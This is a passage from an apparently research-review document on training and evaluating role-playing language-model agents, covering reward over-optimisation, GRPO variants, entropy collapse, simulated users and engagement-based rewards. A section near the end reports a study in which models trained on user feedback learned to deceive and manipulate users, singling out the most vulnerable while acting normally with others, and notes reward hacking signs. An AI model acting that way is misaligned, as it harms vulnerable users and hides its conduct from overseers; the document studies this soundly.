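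The KL penalty in the training objective is meant to guard against this, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given divergence without measurably improving true quality. So it seems to help mainly by keeping the policy from moving too far, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training earlier. A larger policy didn't solve the problem either. It started out better and gained less from training, and its quality peaked at about the same divergence.

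They also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The Harry Potter test set has only roughly 1,341 overlapping pairs. That threshold comes from general instructions and the language models of 2022, so a current model that already knows the books might need fewer examples. But exceeding the threshold guarantees little. Fang and colleagues had nearly 5,000 expert labels, and their ordinary consistency model still did about as well as chance on new characters.

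DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for reply length didn't fix the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Nobody appears to have plotted such a curve for role-play. Plotting one would require people who know the character to judge replies from many stages of training. The existing evidence comes from comparing agents before and after training.

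### A higher average and a less faithful character

In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues noticed that their agents kept producing gestures, thoughts and lines that would suit almost any character, even as rewards rose. They trained three small models on 30,000 role-play prompts, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and tested them on CoSER with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini.

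| Model | Training | CoSER average | Character fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| | GRPO | 45.8 | 34.5 |
| | RAPO | 47.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 42.1 | 35.7 |
| | GRPO | 45.4 | 34.6 |
| | RAPO | 47.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| | GRPO | 43.3 | 35.1 |
| | RAPO | 44.6 | 34.0 |

Training with GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B on three of CoSER's four measures. The largest gain was in how human the characters seemed, which rose from 33.2 to 42.5. Fidelity fell by 3 points, but the average rose by 4.5, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the decline.

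Llama's fidelity rose by almost 5 points. It started much lower, so it may have had more to gain from learning to hold a coherent scene. Training can apparently make a weak role-player more faithful and a better one less so, which would fit the idea that fidelity rises to a peak and then falls. But the table gives only starting and final scores for each model, and confirming this pattern would require scores from the stages in between.

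The fall on Qwen2.5-7B could have other causes. Before each reply, the trained models reasoned about what was happening in the scene, then how the character felt about it, then what the character wanted to do. The untrained model answered directly, and Xu and colleagues say that models of this size have trouble following the reasoning instructions. They don't report repeated training runs, so some of the 3-point fall could be due to chance.

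On CharacterEval, by contrast, GRPO raised the same Qwen model's average across five character-consistency scores from 2.83 to 3.20. The score for behaviour fell from 2.99 to 2.74, while the score for the character's way of speaking rose from 3.01 to 3.70. Whether GRPO damaged fidelity therefore depends partly on which benchmark's definition one uses.

### Credit for the wrong words

The judge's instructions did describe generic gestures as a weakness, but character consistency was only one of four criteria for the answer. The others were fluency, responding to the other person and moving the story forward, and a stock phrase can help with all three. "His eyes narrow" is fluent, reacts to what someone just said and adds some tension, whoever the character is.

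GRPO makes this worse because it gives every word in a reply the same advantage. Suppose Snape narrows his eyes and then takes ten points from Gryffindor for a reason only he would think of. If the reply scores well, training makes both the narrowed eyes and the point deduction more likely. Narrowed eyes also suit hundreds of other characters, so training reinforces them far more often than anything specific to Snape.

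RAPO, the remedy in the paper, gives more credit to words that depend on the character profile. To find them, it uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. RAPO calculates the entropy at each position twice, with the profile and without it, and takes the difference, $s$. If $|s|$ is below 0.1, the word counts as generic and keeps a weight of 1. Otherwise its weight is

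$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + \min(|s|,\ 0.2) & \text{if the reply's advantage is positive} \\ 1 - \min(|s|,\ 0.1) & \text{if it is negative} \end{cases}$$

If a good reply has an advantage of 1.58 and a bad one has −1.58, a generic word that appears in both gets equal and opposite pushes, which cancel out. A word with $|s| = 0.5$ that appears in both gets $1.2 \times 1.58 = 1.90$ from the good reply and $0.9 \times -1.58 = -1.42$ from the bad one, so it becomes more likely overall.

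This protects a character's distinctive language when the rest of a reply is poor. It also favours words that depend on the profile whether or not they improve the reply, which could encourage the kind of fixation that made Shea and Yu's GOLD bot keep returning to pizza. An example in the paper hints at this risk. Selene Orrick, a scientist with amber eyes and a scar across her nose, is entering an underground chamber. The untrained model has her lead the way and tell the others to stay close, which any expedition leader might do. The RAPO model has her narrow her amber eyes, touch her scar, recall a crystal lattice from an earlier expedition and announce "Hexagonal grid. 4.7 meters. Not geological." Her clipped speech is a clear improvement, but she would become tiresome if she touched the scar in every scene.

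Entropy is also a rough way to find the words that matter. Suppose Harry asks Snape for a favour. Without the profile, the model gives "Yes" a 90% probability of being the next word and "No" 10%. The profile reverses these figures. This changes Snape's answer, but the entropy is 0.33 both times, so RAPO treats the word as generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss changes like this. It also counted about half of all tokens in a sample of 100 training examples as specific to the role, which seems too many.

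RAPO had the highest average for all three models, but its effect on fidelity was mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B it undid the loss from GRPO without improving on the untrained model. On Qwen3-4B it raised fidelity by 3.6 points, and on Llama it did slightly worse than GRPO.

In the human study, agents trained with RAPO beat untrained ones 70% of the time, but they beat agents trained with other reinforcement learning methods only 55% to 60% of the time. Each comparison has 60 cases (20 scenes for each of the three models), which gives a margin of error of around 12 points. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that RAPO is better than no training than that it is better than GRPO.

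### When every reply sounds the same

During training with GRPO, the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's replies fell steadily toward zero within 150 steps. This is entropy collapse, in which the model becomes almost certain of every next word. A user who replays a scene then gets nearly the same reply each time. This also hurts training, because five nearly identical replies give GRPO little to compare.

RAPO avoided the collapse because it penalized character-specific words in bad replies less heavily. With the 10% reduction, entropy rose from about 1.3 to 2.0 and stayed there, which is roughly like going from four equally likely words to seven. Without the reduction, entropy fell. With a 20% reduction, it rose to 4.0, equivalent to about 55 equally likely words, before settling back to 2.0. So a fairly small change in the penalty weights can determine whether the model's word choices become narrower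 or more random.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that the replies differ in a way users would care about, since a model could word the same threat in ten ways. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, reward differences in meaning instead. Their method, PPR-GDE, samples several replies to one prompt, converts each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and gives a larger bonus to replies further from the group's average. If all the replies are too similar, none of them gets a bonus.

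A judge also compares the replies in pairs. It sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and training discards the pair if the verdict changes. This removes cases where the judge chose whichever reply came first. Among the winners, shorter replies receive a higher reward, which discourages padding.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B. The last column counts clusters of replies with similar meanings.

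| Training | Consistency with the role's style | Basic answer quality | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| PPR-GDE without the variety reward | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| PPR-GDE without pairwise comparison | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

GRPO removed about 40% of the clusters, and PPR-GDE recovered less than a quarter of that loss. Full recovery may not be the right goal, though. Some of the untrained model's variety presumably came from out-of-character replies, and a model that plays Snape well should have a narrower range than one that sometimes slips out of character.

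The last row of the table shows a small case of Goodhart's law. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with separate scores, the variety reward dominated training. The replies fell into more than twice as many clusters as the untrained model's, while consistency with the role dropped sharply. An embedding can show that a reply is unusual, but irrelevant replies are unusual too. For example, if four of Snape's replies scold Harry and a fifth describes the weather, the fifth earns the highest variety reward.

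PPR-GDE also fails to fix most of the loss in basic answer quality. On this model, the variety reward lowered quality further, from 2.81 without it to 2.60 with it. The tests covered models of at most 3 billion parameters, and no people judged the results.

### When a hundredth of a point decides

Judges often give similar replies nearly the same score, and GRPO then magnifies the differences. *CPO* gives the example of three replies that score 0.5, 0.51 and 0.5. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −0.7, 1.41 and −0.7. If the judge had given the extra hundredth to the first reply, training would have favored that reply instead.

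The paper's remedy, comparative policy optimisation, shows the judge all the replies at once. The judge analyses and ranks them before scoring them. In a test with 50 dialogues and five replies to each, this raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores from 0.44 to 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.30 to 0.51 for GPT-4o.

The judge improved a lot, but the trained agents improved much less. On CharacterEval, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent went from 3.29 to 3.36, compared with 3.30 with GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter version stayed at 3.38, and a Llama agent stayed at 3.20.

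The method looked better in the paper's own arena, where a judge compares agents' conversations with a simulated user. The 7-billion-parameter agent beat its starting model there 75% of the time, but the arena used the same character profiles as the training. Three graduate students favored the trained agent less often, preferring it in 58% of dialogues and the starting model in 36%. Against GRPO, their percentages work out to 25 wins and 18 losses, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

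Comparing replies within a group reduces noise but doesn't correct habits that all the replies share. If every reply is generic, the judge still has to rank one of them first. If the judge favors stock phrases, seeing the replies side by side may only make it choose them more consistently. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this method, using their own prompts and scoring guide, fidelity fell to 28.7, the lowest figure for any model they tested. The original system used a larger judge and more replies per prompt, so this result doesn't test that system, but it does show that group comparison alone isn't enough to protect fidelity.

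### Rewards that a program can check

Another way to deal with an easily fooled judge is to replace it with rewards that a simple program can calculate, as *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does. Before replying, the agent has to pick what the situation calls for from ten labels, such as memory, worldview or emotion, and add a short description. It earns separate rewards for the right label, a description that shares words with the correct one, and a reply that shares words with a reference reply. The method then rescales rewards within groups of similar characters so that easy characters don't dominate the training.

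Word overlap is a crude measure of character, though it gives no credit for empty eloquence unless the words happen to match the reference. In the Harry Potter zoo scene, the reference reply is "I don't know, you stop talking nonsense, please stop targeting me." The reply "Piers is making it up" would keep Harry's secret but shares no words with the reference, while "I was talking to it, please stop" would give the secret away and match on four of its seven words.

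The labels correspond to the dimensions that CharacterBench measures, and the correct answers come from its annotations. Since many of CharacterBench's questions target a single trait, the agent is rewarded for working out which trait a question is testing. That should help on CharacterBench, but it may help much less in ordinary conversation, where nobody is testing a particular trait.

There is some evidence that the benefit carries over to other tests. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on just 650 CharacterBench samples, and its score rose from 3.73 to 3.83 on that benchmark and from 0.727 to 0.769 on SocialBench, a test of social understanding that was not used in training. This is encouraging for small datasets, since most other studies use tens of thousands of examples. But the 650 samples came from a collection with thousands of characters, so they were far more varied than 149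 scenes about Harry.

*VeriRole* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower check. The agent first extracts hints from the context, which are definite facts that bear on the reply, and its reward depends on these hints. *RAIDEN-R1* (2025) had already used a reward of the same name, based on keywords. With a check like this, an agent playing Harry could earn a reward for mentioning Hogwarts when asked where he goes to school.

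VeriRole raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's average by 18.9% on RAIDEN, a role-play benchmark, and by 4.55% on CharacterEval. The difference would make sense if checkable facts matter more in some tests than in others. This kind of reward works well to stop a character from forgetting or inventing things. It helps much less when the right reply leaves something out, as when Harry keeps quiet about the snake.

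### Scoring style on its own

GRPO has a further weakness that better judging can't fix, because it compares replies only with each other. Suppose five replies from Snape score 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for style, when his replies usually score around 0.6. All five barely sound like him, but the third is above the group's average, so its advantage is +2 and training reinforces it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRPO*, therefore keep two sets of rewards. They compare the task reward with the rest of the group, as GRPO does, because some situations are harder than others. They compare the style reward with a running average for the character:

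$$A = \lambda A_{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{style}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.55$$

If Snape's style scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.1, the third reply now gets a style advantage of $(0.3 - 0.6)/0.1 = -3$, and training discourages it.

CRPO also adds a deliberately bad example to each group, a reply the same model writes without the character instructions. Its low style score makes replies with some character stand out more. One example per group was enough, and adding more slightly lowered the results. CRPO also reduces updates from replies that could be either in character or generic, and lets the policy move further from the starting model for characters who are harder to learn.

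The table gives CharacterBench scores for Qwen3-8B. Attribute consistency measures whether the agent's facts about itself match its profile.

| Training | Average | Attribute consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.70 | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.27 |
| GRPO | 3.83 | 4.19 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| Character-R1 | 3.88 | 4.76 | 3.15 | 3.09 |
| CRPO | 4.04 | 4.99 | 3.30 | 3.13 |

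GRPO again raised the average but made the agent less faithful to its profile. CRPO raised the average further and lifted attribute consistency well above the untrained model's. Most of CRPO's benefit came from separating the two rewards. Removing that step lowered the average to 3.81, while removing the bad example left it at 3.94.

But CRPO left the agent less human-like and less engaging than either the untrained model or the GRPO version. The paper claims that CRPO leads substantially on both qualities, but its own results contradict this. The decline was larger with Llama-3.2-3B, where engagement fell from 3.32 to 2.79. An agent can evidently get its facts almost perfect and still become duller to talk to, much like the bots in Shea and Yu's experiment.

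In one of the paper's examples, Xiaoming, a young woman who struggles to support herself, has said that she gets no holidays. The user suggests that her work must be quite flexible. An agent trained with another method agrees that her business is flexible, while the CRPO agent answers, "I don't have any holidays. I need to work every day to support myself!" This is consistent with what she said earlier, but it repeats it. In the reference reply, "Freedom comes at a price", she accepts part of the user's point and still explains why she has no time, which gives a better sense of a person with her own outlook.

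### Good at one benchmark, worse at the others

Models can overfit to a particular idea of good acting even without reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues also tested models trained, without any reward, to imitate role-play dialogue from other teams' datasets.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | CoSER | CharacterBench | CharacterEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 41.3 | 3.64 | 3.09 |
| Fine-tuned on CoSER | 49.0 | 3.50 | 2.87 |
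| Fine-tuned on Crab | 44.8 | 3.62 | 2.84 |
| GRPO | 45.8 | 3.68 | 3.29 |
| RAPO | 47.7 | 3.75 | 3.33 |

The model fine-tuned on CoSER scored highest on CoSER's own benchmark, with 45.2 for fidelity against RAPO's 37.5, but it did worse than the model it started from on the other two benchmarks. The Llama version showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and argue that reinforcement learning generalises better because the model learns a way of reasoning and a set of preferences instead of memorising surface patterns.

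That may be right, but the benchmarks also reward different things. CharacterEval is in Chinese, so training on English novels could lower a model's scores for that reason alone. After fine-tuning on CoSER, the model's human-likeness score on CharacterEval rose from 3.31 to 3.69, while its score for revealing the character's knowledge fell from 2.29 to 1.76. People in novels seldom explain themselves to friends who already know them, so a model that imitates novels will tend to reveal less. This lowers its CharacterEval score, although for many characters it is the more faithful way to talk.

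## Do fixed dialogues predict how an agent fares with real users?

Fixed dialogues can show which agents write good replies, but they are poor predictors of how a long conversation will go. For example, Shea and Yu's GOLD and VaRMI bots scored the same at ranking replies but differently when people chatted with them.

Many role-play benchmarks, including CharacterEval, use fixed-history evaluation, in which the agent continues a dialogue that others wrote. This needs few resources, is easy to repeat, and gives every agent the same input. In the Harry Potter test set, which has the same form, the agent writes one reply per scene and never has to continue the conversation after it.

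### One slip can change the rest of a conversation

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had language models chat with each other in character. One model played Ethan, who, according to his profile, grew up in small-town Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. In his first line, Ethan said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. His partner asked about a memorable rescue, and he described climbing down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. When she asked about the rescue organisation, he said he had been with it for over five years.

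After that first line, Ethan had to contradict either his profile or himself. The model would not have faced this choice in a fixed dialogue where Ethan's earlier lines matched his profile.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of slipping out of character at any turn, so it scores 98% on fixed dialogues. If it never recovers from a slip, the average share of a 50-turn conversation that it spends in character is

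$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50} 0.98^t \approx 0.62$$

If it has a 50% chance of recovering at each turn after a slip, the share is about 96%. These two agents would score the same on a fixed test of clean dialogues, because such a test doesn't measure recovery.

Scoring replies one at a time can also miss an agent's departures from its profile. The judge in Ethan's conversation compared each line with his profile, without the rest of the dialogue. It caught the first two inventions but passed the third, because a long commitment to a conservation group suits someone who loves nature. Comparing the lines with each other doesn't solve this either. For two of the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, agreement with the profile fell as conversations got longer, while agreement between the agent's own lines rose. They suspect that the lines inconsistent with the profile were consistent with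 each other, as Ethan's were.

### Better and worse histories

The borrowed dialogue affects the score even when the agent writes only one reply. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, which introduces PALATE, a benchmark based on free conversation. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds and rewrote the character's side of each twice, once to be specific and vivid and once to be generic and repetitive, without changing the user's messages or the events of the story. Four models then wrote the character's next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and a judge scored these replies out of 5.

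| Model | After the better history | After the worse history | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Average | 4.64 | 4.30 | 0.33 |

Zhu and colleagues report that better histories raised scores by about 0.21 and worse ones lowered them by 0.13, compared with an average of 4.43 for the replies in the original conversations. But the four models never continued the original histories, so both figures mix the effect of the history with the difference between these models and whatever wrote the original replies. GPT-5.1 beat the original average even after the worse history. The 0.33 gap between the two rewritten versions measures the effect of the history more cleanly.

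Zhu and colleagues tested whether the judge simply gave higher marks to any reply that followed a well-written dialogue. They kept the replies and swapped the histories that the judge saw. Replies written after the worse history scored 4.30 when the judge saw that history and 3.85 when it saw the better one. The better history made weak replies look worse by contrast, so the 0.33 gap must come from the replies themselves. The models apparently write better when the preceding text is better.

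This suggests that the Harry Potter test set overstates how well an agent would do with real users, because Rowling wrote the dialogue leading up to each reply. In a real chat, the agent would be continuing from its own earlier lines.

The ranking changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places, but only by a hundredth of a point. GPT-5.1 came first and DeepSeek V4 Pro last either way, although the gap between them grew from 0.37 to 0.84 after the worse history. A developer could still have used the fixed test to choose between these models, but it would have given a poor idea of how much the choice mattered. The experiment also doesn't measure how mistakes build up, because the models' replies never became part of the history.

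### Sixteen models and five users

For PALATE's main test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed dialogue with a simulated user. Gusev had already done this in *PingPong* (2024) by prompting a language model to play the user. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, who had each written about 1,000 messages to a role-playing agent and rated the replies.

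Training made the simulators much more realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real person's message from a pair, it chose the trained simulator's message 56% of the time. It chose the message of a general model that had only a description of the user 24% of the time. (A perfect imitation would score 50%.)

Each simulator then talked with 16 models playing ten characters, twice per character, for a total of 1,600 conversations. GPT-5.5 scored each conversation for general quality and for how much the simulated user would have enjoyed it. The table shows the enjoyment scores, out of 5, for the best model and two others.

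| User | Best model | Its score | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen3-Max | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.37 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.61 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.21 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.53 | 3.46 | 2.83 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.88 |

Zhu and colleagues treat as a main finding that no model was best for every user. But most winners led by 0.03 or less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was within 0.07 of the best score for every user. Qwen3-Max is better evidence that users differ, because it ranked first for one user and thirteenth for another.

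CoSER's 70-billion-parameter model, which specialises in dialogue from books, came last overall. Book-trained models also did poorly on other teams' static benchmarks. But CoSER's model is built on Llama 3.1, released in 2024, so its age may explain its low ranking as much as its training does.

The judge scored enjoyment with a personalised rubric, a list of one user's likes and dislikes. Another language model wrote each rubric from the user's past ratings. One user liked characters who show warmth slowly and through actions, while another liked playful banter and tough affection.

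Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics on held-out conversations. Given two replies from the same conversation, the personalised rubrics matched the user's ratings on which was better 61.3% of the time. A generic quality rubric did so 48.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

That comparison overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the judge with the personalised rubric also saw how the user reacted to each reply. The figures were 55.1% and 48.0% when neither judge saw the reaction, and 61.3% and 50.7% when both did. The results also vary a lot between users, with the personalised rubrics right 71% and 74% of the time for two of them but only 53% to 54% for the other three.

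Even so, the generic score did no better than guessing, which counts against using such a score as a reward. But the test was hard, because the same model wrote all the replies and users rated most of them highly. A generic rubric may still distinguish a good model from a bad one.

### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

PALATE has no ranking of the 16 models by real people, so nobody knows whether its own ranking is right. Other judges agreed fairly well with GPT-5.5 on single replies but less on whole conversations, where the rank correlation was 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.53 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five volunteers are also too few to represent the users of a popular service.

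*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) describes "echoing", a failure in conversations between two models in which one gradually starts to mirror the other. If a simulated user starts to talk like Snape, the agent playing Snape may get a low score for a problem it would rarely have with a person.

A simulated user can also sound human and still judge an agent's work badly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or judging one agent more leniently. They tried four existing methods for checking simulators. None caught more than six of the faults, and all four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. The tasks included building web apps, but a simulated user could just as easily favour one model's style of role-play. PALATE's checks on its simulators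 mostly measured whether they wrote like the real user, so those checks might not catch such favouritism.

In *DynSess*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with the judgments of people who had talked to the agents. Three professional annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models, using eight characters, and rated each model. The table shows how often each scoring method put two models in the same order as the annotators did.

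| Scoring method | Interactive ability | Human-likeness | Role consistency | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharacterJudge, reply by reply | 27% | 40% | 53% | 57% |
| CharacterRM, reply by reply | – | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| DynSess-Eval, whole conversation | 83% | 77% | 67% | 73% |

CharacterJudge and CharacterRM, both trained on fixed dialogues, did about as well as guessing or worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem such judges can miss, in which an agent ends every message to an upset user with a question like "Did something happen?" Each question seems attentive on its own, but after ten the agent sounds like a machine.

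Scoring whole conversations had the smallest advantage on role consistency, the measure closest to character fidelity. The lead there was 67% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance because five models give only ten pairs to rank. Zhang and colleagues had also tuned their method on a small set of human ratings. The evidence against scoring single replies is therefore strong for interactive ability but fairly weak for fidelity.

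### Training on whole conversations

If the problem is that an agent never learns to live with its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to train it on conversations it has helped to write. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with PPO. A small Llama model played a chat partner, a student or a therapy patient, and talked with another model. A larger Llama model, acting as judge, checked each of its lines against the profile. The consistency of a conversation with $T$ such lines is

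$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 if line $r_t$ fits the profile $P$ and 0 if it contradicts it. During training, each line earned its own reward, and the model saw the whole conversation so far before writing the next one.

The study compared PPO with two methods that learn from a fixed set of dialogues, plain imitation and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. The labels came from the judge's consistency scores.

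| Role | Untrained | Imitation | KTO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

For the chat partner, imitation worked as well as PPO, so fixed dialogues were enough. For the other two roles, only PPO helped much, and KTO left the model less consistent than before. This is one of the few direct comparisons between fixed labelled replies and fresh conversations, and fresh conversations worked better when the role was difficult. However, the comparison included only one method of learning from fixed labels, and DPO might have done better.

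Drift also depended on the role. The untrained patient's consistency fell from 0.738 in conversations of 10 lines to 0.571 in conversations of 60. After PPO training, it fell from 0.953 to 0.877. The untrained student hardly drifted, and the untrained chat partner became more consistent in longer conversations. Each of these figures comes from about ten conversations, so small differences mean little.

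The same kind of judge supplied the reward and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The judge also applied consistency too rigidly. One patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less put together than he pretends to be. The judge marked this line as inconsistent with his profession. But getting someone like Henry to open up is much of the point of therapy, and an agent trained on this reward would learn not to open up. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified change. The same reward would be a bad fit for Harry, whose feelings about other people change over seven books.

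A newer method, *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), needs no reward and uses one model as both teacher and student. The student gets a character summary of about 100 tokens and generates its side of a long conversation. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, gets a full profile of about 2,000 tokens and calculates how likely each possible next word is at every point in the student's replies. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own conversations, which run up to 40 turns, it also learns how to continue after a reply that was slightly wrong.

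Between 10 and 60 turns, the OSPD model's consistency fell from 88.2 to 83.0 out of 100. A model trained by imitation fell from 82 to 60, and one trained with Abdulhai and colleagues' method fell from 86 to 74. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 6 points to 23, so a short test would have missed most of the difference. These scores are automatic, and the OSPD team used its own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' method.

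Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on either single replies or ten-turn stretches of conversation, and had people judge the results. DSPO, their version of DPO, trains on pairs of stretches in which one is preferred to the other. GSRPO, their version of GRPO, has the agent hold several conversations with a simulated user and scores each conversation as a whole.

| Training | Human rating (1–5) | Judge's rating (1–5) |
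| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 3.32 | 4.16 |
| DPO on single replies | 3.22 | 4.17 |
| GRPO on single replies | 3.34 | 4.30 |
| DSPO on stretches of conversation | 3.37 | 4.28 |
| GSRPO on whole conversations | 3.35 | 4.46 |

GSRPO raised the judge's rating by 0.30 but the human rating by only 0.03. For human-likeness, the judge's rating rose from 4.13 to 4.50 while the human rating fell from 3.31 to 3.25. Scoring whole conversations therefore doesn't protect against over-optimisation, even when the judge agrees with people unusually well. GSRPO did make the agent better at driving the story forward, where the human rating rose from 3.21 to 3.39.

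Rewarding whole conversations also worsens GRPO's tendency to credit the wrong words. If Snape gives nine excellent replies and one terrible one, a high score reinforces all ten. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each line, but that reward can't capture a pattern across lines, such as ending every message with a question.

In the same study, people rated ByteDance's specialised character model, Doubao-1.5-pro-character, highest of the existing models (3.38), and CoSER's 70-billion-parameter model lowest (2.96). So specialising in role-play doesn't necessarily make an agent worse in conversation.

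### Would live users give a better reward?

Real users could in principle replace both the simulator and the judge. Chai, a chatbot company, tried this early on. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it and bad if it was the last in the conversation. Chai then used the model to rerank the chatbot's replies.

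In tests on live users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The reward model kept improving as its training data grew from 62,000 replies to 24 million, which is more labels than anyone could collect from Harry Potter fans.

The labels are crude, though, because the reward measures whether people keep talking, which is only loosely related to character fidelity. The last reply looks bad even if the user only left for dinner, and Snape's out-of-character replies look good if the user stays to argue with him.

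A more serious problem is that an agent can win users' approval by manipulating or deceiving them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to do both. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else.

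Average results would hardly reveal such behaviour. If manipulation raised approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. The incentive is still strong, because training rewards the agent for whatever wins each user's approval. The study used simulated users, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real products, where the harm to vulnerable people would be much more serious.

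Meta has since published the most detailed account of training character chatbots with real users. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict several user reactions, such as thumbs-up and whether the user continued, but found these signals too noisy to be the main reward. They based the main reward on paid annotators' preferences instead, and used two of the user signals to help select training examples. They then tested each version live with randomly chosen users, and seven of the eight versions released after launch were more engaging.

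Meta's reinforcement learning used fixed dialogues. The model added one reply to a real conversation, and training changed only that reply. So fixed dialogues can produce an agent that real users prefer, but the result depends heavily on whose dialogues they are. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on conversations from its latest version and, separately, on conversations from older versions. Use per active user was 10.6% higher when they trained it on the recent conversations. The Harry Potter dialogues are further from an agent's own conversations than either set, because no agent took part in them.

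Labels went out of date quickly too. A reward model trained on annotations up to September 2024 was right 61% of the time on live chats from its most recent batch of data, but 50% to 51% of the time on the batches from October, November and December. Adding new annotations restored its accuracy on each new batch, but a test set labelled once, in 2023, gets no new annotations.

Version 12 shows why the live tests were necessary. On user conversations, the reward model gave version 12's replies a win rate of 70.7% against the previous version's, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But use per active user fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%, which could have been a warning. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation.

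*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the company MiniMax, describes using feedback from real users more directly, as a reward for role-play. The company first tries to remove noise and bias from the feedback, and it monitors the model's entropy during training for signs of reward hacking. The report gives no figures for how well this works.

Engagement and fidelity don't have to conflict. Between versions 2 and 8 of Meta's model, the share of replies that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, according to an LLM judge. This improvement didn't come from engagement alone, since Meta also had annotators challenge the characters, then mark and rewrite replies that broke the description.

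## What can a test set measure after it has been used in training?

Once a developer has trained an agent on a test set, the agent's score on it mostly shows how well the agent learned those particular items. The score is much weaker evidence of how the agent will perform in scenes it hasn't seen. How much weaker depends on how the developer used the test set in training.

### Four ways into training

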